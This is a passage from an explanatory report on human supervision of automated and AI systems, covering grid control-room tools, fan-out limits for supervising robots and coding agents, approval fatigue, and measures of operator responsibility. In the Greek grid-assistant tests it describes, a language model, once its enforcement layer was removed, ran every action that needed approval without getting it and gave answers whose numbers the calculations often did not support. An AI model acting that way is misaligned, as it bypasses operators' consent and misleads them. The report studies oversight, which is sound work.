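| Alternative all day | 87 + 82 + 87 + *s* = 256 + *s* | *s* is between 3 and 13 |
| Alternative in the middle period only | 85 + 82 + 86 + 2*s* = 253 + 2*s* | *s* is below 3 |

*s* expresses how much trouble and risk people will accept in return for a lower load, so the power flows do not determine it. GridOptions weighs five objectives by trying many random sets of weights and finding the best plans for each set. It then groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ in useful ways. The developers call this AI, but the first version contained no machine learning, which they list as a possible way to speed it up.

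The operator sees a table with the highest load in each hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Other views show the load on each line and the exact position of each switch. Viebahn and colleagues leave the choice to the operator, partly because the operator may have information the software lacked, such as the telephone call about the repair crew in the overloaded-line example. The operator also arranges the switching, sometimes by telephone because some equipment has no remote control.

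TenneT's first deployment gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, which TenneT would update perhaps once a month after going through new plans with them. It did not issue new plans every day because the calculation took too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before using it. The shortlist resembles the "plays" that Miller and Parasuraman proposed. A fixed list may not contain the best plan for an unusual day, but operators understand the plans on it and have had some say in choosing them.

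According to the developers, simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent compared with no switching. That figure depends on forecasts, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues say GridOptions still needs a measure of uncertainty, among other things. The flight-planning program that Layton and colleagues tested also lacked one. Operators can't yet enter their own plan in GridOptions and compare it with the tool's plans.

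### What eight operators' scores can tell

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire about trust. Three later did a few larger tasks while the researchers recorded their actions.

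| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every small task without help, two had questions about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. For the second part, the researchers chose two operators because they had done so well in the first, and added one who had done less well. So the usability score comes mainly from people who already handled the tool easily.

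The test included no case in which GridOptions gave poor advice, so the scores show that operators can use the tool but not whether they would notice a bad plan. This is a serious gap, because the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment did worse with an incorrect display than with none. A similar test of GridOptions could include plans that rely on a wrong forecast or conflict with maintenance work, and count how many the operators reject.

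Trust should match how often the plans are right, so a trust score of 69.2 is neither good nor bad by itself. The evaluation did not measure how often the plans were right. The questionnaire also asked about AI tools in general, which the operators had little experience with.

The recordings also show how the operators divided the work with the software. They first looked at the normal arrangement and identified the overloaded hours and lines, and only then called up the alternative plans. They had therefore diagnosed the problem themselves before they saw a solution, unlike the pilots in the flight-planning experiment who received a suggested route at the start.

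Operators followed the expected sequence, except that they sometimes skipped the last step, checking the drawings for the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This is reasonable when the shortlist is fixed. If TenneT started using new plans every day, an operator with the same habit could accept a plan that switches something unexpected. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were most likely to miss this kind of problem.

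The eight operators reported no workload, so the tasks were much easier than a difficult day in the control room. Viebahn and colleagues write that people with so little to do would be expected to check the AI more, and that a stressful situation might give different results. They also see the operators' moderate trust as a reason for further study, since people who trust AI less might use the tool differently.

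### Swissgrid's Optimizer: from adviser to autopilot

Swissgrid has completely automated a narrower task. Generation and consumption have to match at every moment, and when they differ from the forecast, Swissgrid makes up the difference with control energy, a reserve it buys on several markets. The automated system predicts the size of the imbalance and activates the cheapest suitable offers in time.

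Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* gives Swissgrid's own account of how software took over the activation of control energy. The Optimizer grew out of several master's theses and began as an advisory tool. Operators were sceptical because they had been activating control energy for decades, and they hardly used the tool, partly because it took up too much of their time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to help increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that predicts the need for control energy, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without operator approval. Operators regularly check the results.

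William Rouse's concern about overloaded people applies to the advisory version. Operators had to find time for the tool on busy days, when its advice would have been most useful. The autopilot solves that problem, but operators no longer decide on each activation. Steiner does not mention an intermediate stage in which operators had limited time to veto an activation.

One of the team's goals was to maximize the usage rate. This rate is a poor measure of success because an autopilot is in use whenever nobody switches it off, however good or bad its choices are. Operators may have ignored the advisory version because it was inconvenient, gave poor advice, or both.

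The task suits automation better than many others in a control room because the same decision recurs often, cost provides a clear criterion, and a later activation can usually correct a small error. A persistent error would be more serious. If the software misread the imbalance, it could keep activating energy in the wrong direction until an operator noticed. If the operator checked every half hour, for instance, an error would last 15 minutes on average before the next check.

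Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, calls the autopilot a success but gives no figures for costs, prediction errors or interventions. He also does not explain how operators can override it or what happens if it fails, and their remaining authority depends on those details. The autopilot would be at level 7 on the ten-level scale if it always reports its actions and level 8 if operators have to look them up. To judge the result, Swissgrid would have to compare the cost and size of imbalances on similar days before and after the change, and record how often operators stepped in and whether they were right to.

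Bainbridge's argument about lost practice also applies here. Operators who only check the software's results no longer practise choosing control energy, but may have to do it when the software fails. Swissgrid plans to develop the Optimizer into a family of products for further automation.

### A language model that has to wait for approval

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, let operators ask questions in ordinary language, but they sometimes make up numbers or call the wrong program. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for the Greek transmission grid to limit these errors. The language model chooses one of nine analysis tools and fills in the inputs. Conventional software then does the calculations, using measurements and a network model with 46 lines.

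A separate layer of program code stands between the language model and the tools. It enforces four rules:

- Only tools on an approved list can run.
- The assistant has to stop after a set number of steps, normally five.
- Actions with side effects need the operator's approval.
- Every number in an answer must come from the calculations or the checked inputs.

To enforce the last rule, the layer gives the model a label for each result, such as F1 or F2. The model writes the label in its answer, and the layer replaces it with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

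For an action that needs approval, the layer issues a token, a single-use digital permit. It is valid for one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs, and in the tests it normally expired after five minutes. Under this form of management by consent, the operator has to confirm the action in a separate prompt, so typing "approved" into the conversation has no effect.

Only three of the nine tools need approval. One simulates line failures, and the other two start forecasts. None of them switches anything on the real grid, so the assistant belongs in the first mode despite its approval step.

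Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 test tasks, including routine questions, cases with missing data and attempts to trick the assistant. They ran each task three times with each of four language models, and the layer enforced all four rules in all 1,416 runs. They then removed the layer and repeated the tasks with one of the models. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without getting it, and the calculations supported the numbers in only 39 per cent of the answers.

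Removing only the approval step also let all 45 runs go ahead. This is good evidence for placing the check outside the language model, since the model never held an action back on its own. The 39 per cent is harder to interpret because the researchers had also changed the model's instructions and the form in which it received the results, which may have contributed.

Only 180 of the 1,416 runs tested the approval rule. If the rule failed in a share *p* of such runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 180 would be (1 − *p*)^180, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.65 per cent. The test results alone therefore can't exclude a failure rate of about one in 60, and the 180 runs repeated the same 15 tasks. The better reason to expect reliable enforcement is that the model can't bypass the layer, as long as the code has no errors.

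Test software approved the proposals in place of human operators. In a longer test with one model, 3 of 60 ordinary approval requests were wrong because the model proposed to simulate the failure of one line when the task had named two. The layer correctly held these proposals for approval but could not detect the error. To catch it, an operator would have had to compare the proposal with the original request.

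The layer also could not stop the model from giving correct numbers for the wrong question. In 11 of 310 routine runs, the model chose the wrong data, date or other input, such as solar output instead of wind. The answers named their source, so an attentive operator could have noticed the mistake, but Olson and Sarter's results suggest that not everyone would. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to test whether operators catch such mistakes, and whether they work faster and better with the assistant than with their usual displays.

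The possible benefit is convenience, because a single request replaces five to eight steps on the usual displays and the answer typically arrives in about two seconds. When the researchers replaced the language model with fixed rules for choosing a tool, the system remained just as safe but completed 77 per cent of the routine tasks, compared with 92 per cent with the model.

Other grid companies are at an earlier stage. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe plans at RTE, the French transmission system operator, for AI agents that break a grid study into steps, show the plan to an expert and run the simulations once the expert agrees. They want to give each user only the tools for their role, so that grid operators could not call functions meant for grid planners. Their tests are preliminary, and they have not yet done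 user studies. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot project in California in which a language model would help check requests for planned maintenance.

Regulators are still finding out how widely utilities use AI tools. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

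### Joint decisions and what operators expect

None of the three systems in the table reaches the middle mode, in which the operator and the software both make decisions. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis in design, examines how tools like GridOptions, which now pass advice in one direction only, could reach this mode. It proposes interfaces that adapt to the time available and let the initiative shift between operator and software.

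Sharing decisions between an operator and an AI tool could cause the same surprises as adaptive automation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want GridOptions to prove reliable, robust and easy to explain before TenneT considers anything more advanced. That order makes sense because an operator who shares decisions with a tool has less opportunity to check each one.

The time available matters in other control rooms too. In air traffic management, some software helps plan airspace use up to seven days ahead, so staff have plenty of time to review a recommendation. A controller has far less time when aircraft are already in the air. Railways also use software that suggests new routes to dispatchers while trains are running. All of these can count as AI-assisted human control, but a person with days to decide has much more real authority than one with seconds.

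Operators seem to want more automation but also worry about it. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators indicated that the less predictable supply of power requires more active balancing and that automation is essential. They also raised concerns about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems contributed to their hesitation.

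Fifteen people are too few to show how common these views are, but their reasons are plausible. A new tool can add to the workload even if its advice is good, as the first version of the Optimizer did. Svensson's earlier thesis, *Being in Control* (2025), adds that operators' work has shifted from monitoring to action, but that automation is expected to make it more passive again and so cause difficulties when systems fail.

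### When only some companies use AI

A grid also depends on many companies that respond to one another, and some will adopt AI before others. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates this situation. It is a working paper for the American research organisation RAND and has not been formally peer reviewed. The simulation includes companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers, but not control-room staff.

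In each round, one randomly chosen company may change how much power it generates or takes. It usually picks the option that pays best, but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of choosing option *a* is

exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / the sum of exp(*T* × *u*) over all available options,

where *u* is the payoff and *T* determines how strongly the company favours better options. A company with AI can choose from all its options, while a company without AI can only choose options close to its current one. The researchers ran each mix of companies 50 times, for 1,000 rounds each, and measured the total benefit to all players, with a penalty when generation and consumption did not match.

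With a few AI users, the total benefit rose and stayed high. With more, it rose faster, but in more runs it later dropped much lower and usually stayed there. A company using AI had every option open to it and occasionally made a large, harmful change that the next companies to move often could not make up for. Companies without AI made only small mistakes.

Tapia and colleagues' explanation does not require a sharp threshold, although they write of a "critical mass" of AI users. Suppose each choice by an AI user has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a harmful change that nobody can correct. If AI users make 100 of the 1,000 choices, the chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10 per cent. It rises to 39 per cent if they make 500 of the choices and 63 per cent if they make all 1,000.

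The result also depends on what the researchers meant by AI. They tested three other advantages separately: deciding more often, losing contact with the network less often, and choosing the best option more reliably. None of these caused the decline. A real AI tool might well offer a wider choice and also choose better, and choosing better could offset the risk from the wider choice. The model has no lines that can overload, so it cannot show a blackout spreading. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they had adapted. Their copy sometimes dropped to the lower level before they had added any AI.

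RAND's summary for general readers says that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves, but in the simulation those companies only had fewer options. The summary also recommends active human oversight and protected environments for testing AI before companies use it on the grid. Both recommendations may be wise, but the simulation did not test them.

The study more directly supports limiting how much an automated decision can change at once. When the researchers restricted AI users to small changes, the total benefit no longer collapsed, but it settled below the level reached with only a few unrestricted AI users. Boeing put a similar limit on the redesigned MCAS.

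## How many machines or AI agents can one person supervise?

Software that can work longer without help leaves the operator with spare time, and a company may want to fill that time by giving the operator more machines to supervise. Researchers who study robots and uncrewed aircraft use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can serve. They calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back up:

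fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The operator can help four other robots during those 60 seconds, so the fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that a robot may also have to wait for attention, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The paper adds this waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 15 seconds, the fan-out falls to 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

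### When several machines need help at once

An operator can serve five robots without delay only if they need help one after another. Each robot needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75-second cycle, so five take up all of the operator's time. If all five need help at once, the last one waits 60 seconds and the average wait is 30 seconds.

In practice both times vary. If they vary randomly around the same averages, as simple queueing models assume, each robot waits about 7 seconds when there are three robots and about 19 seconds when there are five. Waiting time depends on the number of robots, but the formula treats it as a fixed input when calculating that number. A company that measures short waits with three robots can't assume waits will stay short with six.

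Operators also need some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including one by Cummings and Guerlain from 2007, in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, three robots would keep the operator busy 60 per cent of the time and four would keep them busy 80 per cent, so this limit also allows only three.

Adding all waiting time to the interaction time gives a rather cautious estimate of how many robots one operator can supervise, because it counts some of the operator's time twice. While one robot queues, the operator is helping another, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time. Waiting caused by a problem the operator overlooked is different, because the operator's time is lost as well as the robot's. The caution makes more sense for an aircraft that is running out of fuel than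 for a robot that can safely stand still.

The formula also assumes that the machines are alike and work independently. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that existing fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables mix what the robot can do with how the person behaves. Interaction time, for instance, depends on how complicated the robot's problem is and how quickly the operator understands it.

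### An experiment with four aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

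Three people used each of four versions of a planning aid:

- The first listed the schedule in a table.
- The second showed it as a timeline.
- The third also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention together, and recommended changes.
- The fourth showed the timeline and used management by exception: it armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

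Most of the waiting occurred because participants had not noticed that an aircraft needed them. For example, they forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a danger area. Such lapses accounted for 63 per cent of waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 per cent even with automatic firing, and by up to 67 per cent in other versions.

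The participants who received recommendations struggled in the harder session. They lost track of the aircraft while they kept trying to perfect the schedule, and following one recommendation sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere. Long queues built up late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had. The recommendations were supposed to prevent overload, but working on the schedule took attention away from other tasks.

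With three people per version, one or two individuals could account for much of the difference between versions. The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed when the participant was doing nothing, so they may have included time someone spent thinking about the problem. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how performance changes with the number of aircraft. The fan-outs are calculated, and Cummings and Mitchell intended them as upper limits.

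Other researchers have reported very different numbers. In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell list, operators controlled between one and 12 aircraft. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15, but only if the operator just monitored whether the aircraft were working properly and didn't manage their missions or equipment. A maximum number of machines means little without a description of what the operator has to do for each one.

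### How many coding agents do developers run?

Software developers now face a similar problem with coding agents, AI programs that write code, run commands and test the results. A developer can start several agents on different tasks and answer their questions as they work. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their research organisation who regularly did this. Most ran two to four agents at a time, most commonly three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort, and some took a while to notice that an agent had stopped to ask a question.

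The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then built a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen Microsoft developers worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without. They had 20 minutes for the six tasks in each.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
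| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last is not. Developers also did not feel that their interventions redirected the agents more successfully. The dashboard reduced the kind of waiting that Cummings and Mitchell found lowered fan-out the most, but it did not make the agents' work easier to judge. The experiment left out most of the judging, because developers did not have to review the code. Reviewing it would probably have reduced the number of agents they could supervise.

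Coding agents often don't work independently either. Two agents may change the same file, or one may need the other's result. Eleven of the 14 people interviewed divided the work so that agents would not interfere with one another. One interviewee found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.

An agent can ask for help before the developer notices a problem, but its question may have to wait behind others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. An agent can search for the missing information itself, which takes time and may fail, or ask early and continue with other parts of the task. The better choice depends partly on what the other agents need, which a single agent may not know.

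### What do people do with requests for approval?

Developers can also save time by approving fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default (management by consent), but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent during a "turn", the period from when it starts working until it stops.

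| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

For automatic approval, newer users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had reached 750. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures are Anthropic's own and cover the use of only one of its products. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, so the figures do not show how much any one person changed.

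More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. An agent that runs without stopping for approval also gives the user more chances to interrupt. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) support this point, since people described long exchanges with AI systems in which they stayed active without thinking about the content.

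Requiring a person to approve every action does not guarantee that they pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents. People may find it easier to object to a plan, which describes what the agent intends to do, than to a single technical command.

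Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous requests. During a coding study, it replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

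Anthropic published this test to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the 13.6 per cent may be too low for ordinary use. The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the test, and a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The decline within sessions is more convincing because it fits earlier experiments on attention and reliable machines.

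Smaller independent studies support the same conclusion. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver. Software that uses past approvals to learn which actions to allow could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as real consent.

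Some approval requests also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that requests show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. Even a strict procedure, such as the approval tokens in the Greek grid assistant, can only confirm that somebody agreed to an action.

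Auto mode returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This resembles the problem Bainbridge described, because a person who has stopped following the agent has to take over when its work has become unusually hard to approve.

### Checking takes longer than approving

The length of an agent's turn can serve as a rough estimate of neglect time in the fan-out formula. Anthropic found a median turn of about 45 seconds. If a developer needs 15 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out is 45 / 15 + 1 = 4, close to the number of agents that developers in Long and colleagues' study normally ran. If proper checking takes 90 seconds, the fan-out is only 1.5, and the developer can't keep even two agents continuously at work.

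Longer turns don't necessarily let one person supervise more agents. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though they later became somewhat shorter. If checking 45 minutes of work takes 15 minutes, the fan-out is still 4. It rises only if checking time grows more slowly than working time.

A supervisor can hardly read everything a coding agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce roughly 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an adult reads about five. At 40 tokens a second, a minute of output takes about seven and a half minutes to read, which gives a fan-out of 1.1 agents per person. Developers therefore have to rely on summaries, samples or automatic tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an earlier finding that developers had trouble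 reviewing unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes accepted passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

A more basic difference is that neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, while a turn ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts it. An agent may misunderstand the task after ten seconds and keep working for another 40 minutes. Automatic approval makes this more likely to go unnoticed, because the agent stops less often but doesn't stay reliable for any longer. The mistake can also be harder to see than an aircraft circling over its target, which shows on the map, because wrong code can look finished.

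Coding tasks vary much more than the missions of four identical aircraft, so an average from small tasks may not apply to large ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that the 17 developers it studied mostly delegated fairly small tasks, so they did not have to watch the agents live and could review the results more easily afterwards.

A company that wants to know how many agents one person can supervise should measure how much work needs checking and how long the checks take, as well as the agents' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's. Someone who can properly review 30 results an hour could therefore supervise about 77 results an hour from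 the first system or 101 from the second.

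## Who is responsible when the operator had little control?

Someone who approves a machine's proposal without being able to check it has formally made the decision and usually has to answer for it, even though the machine in practice determines the result. In the 1980s the American researcher David Woods and his colleagues described this as a responsibility-authority double bind.

Woods wrote about expert systems, programs that diagnosed a problem and offered the user a solution. Users had to filter out the bad solutions, but often could not recognise one without working through the whole problem again. Users who accept the machine's solution are responsible for its mistakes, but if they reject the solution, they may later have to explain why they ignored a machine that is usually right.

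*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) points out that giving operators more authority does not always solve the problem. An operator may have full authority but face software that is too opaque to judge, or may be free to override the machine at any time but rarely change what happens by doing so.

### Counting mismatches during a descent

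Designers can look for such mismatches before they build a system. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a NASA-funded study by Johnson at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lists the functions that make up a job and records who or what carries out each one and who answers for its outcome. "Authority" here means being assigned to carry out a function. While the autopilot controls the airspeed, the pilot lacks authority over it, even though the pilot can switch the autopilot off.

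If the autopilot controls the airspeed but the pilot is responsible for it, the pilot has to check that the autopilot controls it properly. The study therefore counts both the functions where authority and responsibility are mismatched and the monitoring tasks that these mismatches create.

The test case was an airliner's arrival and approach, with a computer model in place of the pilot. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work: highly automated, mostly automated, mixed and mostly manual. They combined these with four scenarios (a normal descent, a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind), three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits on how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, for a total of 144 combinations.

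If the pilot is responsible for the whole flight, each function that moves to the automation widens the gap between what the pilot is responsible for and what the pilot controls. The pilot has less control work but must monitor the automation. In simulation, a pilot with too much to do postpones less important tasks, which can include monitoring. The pilot is then still responsible for automated functions that he or she has no time to monitor.

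In the example of the overloaded power line, suppose the operator is responsible for forecasting the flow, choosing a remedy and switching the breakers. If a machine does all three, there are three mismatches and the operator has three things to check. Counting mismatches is useful for comparing designs, but the count treats a mismatch over a cabin light the same as one over the aircraft's height. It also does not show whether a pilot who notices an error has time to correct it.

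### How much of the outcome comes from the operator?

Douer and Meyer measure the operator's causal responsibility as a share between 0 and 1. They take the uncertainty that is left about the outcome once the machine's part is known, and divide it by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

*Z* is the action finally taken, and *Y* is everything the machine contributed. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome with two equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

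Suppose an alert is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the operator departs from each equally often. The outcome is then also "yes" half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If the operator departs from the alert 10 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47.

| How often the operator departs from the alert | Operator's share |
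|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The operator's share of responsibility is much larger than the percentage of cases in which they depart from the alert, because the share depends on how well someone could predict the outcome from the alert alone. Even occasional departures make that prediction much less certain.

The last two rows show a weakness of the measure, which captures how far the outcome depends on something other than the machine, but not whether the operator contributed anything sensible. An operator who ignores the alert and tosses a coin gets the full share, while one who always does the opposite of the alert gets none, because the alert still determines the outcome.

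Douer and Meyer calculate the share of responsibility that a perfectly rational operator would have. In their example, this share falls below 20 per cent when the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling real targets from harmless objects, and is close to zero when it is three times as good. The share rises again if the designers and the operator disagree strongly about which errors matter most, because a rational operator then has reason to rely less on a machine built to someone else's priorities.

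The measure gives the same result for management by consent and management by exception, since the operator has the same information under both. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two is not always as large as people think. But their model leaves out time, so it can't account for missed messages, and the two arrangements differ most when the operator misses one. It also assumes that behaviour is stable, so learning and tiredness can distort the result.

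### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested whether people behave as the calculation predicts. Students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. An automated aid showed red for "defective" or green for "intact". Students lost two points for accepting a defective product and one point for rejecting an intact one.

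The first experiment had 60 students. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and the others had an easier task. Everyone worked with a poor aid, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a good one, which was right 87 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two good aids, one of which used a much lower threshold for showing red and so raised many false alarms.

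| Task and aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, poor aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, good aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, poor aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, good aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: hard task, good aid | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: hard task, good aid with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

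The correlation of 0.98 between the calculated and measured averages shows that the model predicts where people will contribute more or less, but not that it predicts the amount correctly. Students with the hard task and a good aid contributed more than three times as much as they should have. In the first experiment, these students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the aid. Their share of the outcome was larger because they overestimated their own judgement.

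How responsible the students felt followed roughly the same pattern as their measured share. It depended most on how good they thought the aid was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. The students were mostly engineering undergraduates who learned after each decision whether they had been right. Operators often don't get feedback that quickly, so their sense of their own contribution may be less accurate.

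### Who took the blame at the dairy?

Other people may judge the operator differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor gives this signal for a tank that still contains milk. But the sensors send about 144 correct alerts a day, so 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct.

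An operator who doubts an alert to flush a tank can climb up and look inside. If the tank is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels. Flushing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operators estimated that they could guess a tank's state correctly nine times in ten, but even when an operator thinks the tank contains milk, the chance that it does is only about 0.2 per cent. Flushing therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. A rational operator always follows the alert, so the operator's calculated share of the responsibility is zero.

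The researchers described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In the first, the operator flushed a tank at once, although the shift supervisor had filled it half an hour earlier. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought this was mostly right. The other four, including the supervisor and the chief financial officer, held the operator in the story fully or almost fully responsible.

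In another incident, the operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the tank was empty. Most of the five thought this was a proper decision, yet three still held the operator responsible for the cost of the delay. The operator could therefore be blamed for trusting the alert or for doubting it, the double bind that Woods described.

Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people's answers are only an anecdote. The supervisor also had a reasonable argument that the operator could have called him. The calculation considers only flushing the tank or climbing it. If a call would settle the question, it is worth making whenever the operator has doubts and the call costs less than about 11 shekels. When the operator has no doubts, a call would save only 0.14 shekels on average. Whether the operator deserved blame therefore depends on whether there was a reason for doubt that morning,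 which can't be determined from an average over many months.

### Is a small share an excuse?

The dairy is one case of a general objection that causing an outcome is not the same as deserving blame for it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) treats a causal connection as a precondition for blame, because without one it is doubtful that a person could foresee or control what happened. But according to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that a robot may cause an injury and still not deserve blame, since it has no intentions and no sense of moral reasons. The philosopher Sven Nyholm holds that people who set a machine's goals and supervise it should answer for the result even if the machine does most of the work.

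The objection also applies in reverse. An operator who follows every alert has a zero share of responsibility, whether he or she does so for good reasons or from not paying attention.

Douer and Meyer accept that their average cannot judge a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two further measures. One is how much of the information behind a decision came from the person rather than the machine. The other is how reasonable the person's choice was, given everything he or she knew at the time:

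reasonableness = exp(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action).

In one example, a system reports a danger. The report alone would make the danger 72 per cent likely, while what the operator sees would, on its own, make it only 1 per cent likely. Together they make it 8 per cent likely. A correct decision earns 10 points, a needless action loses 10 and a missed danger loses 20.

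| Choice | Expected value | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
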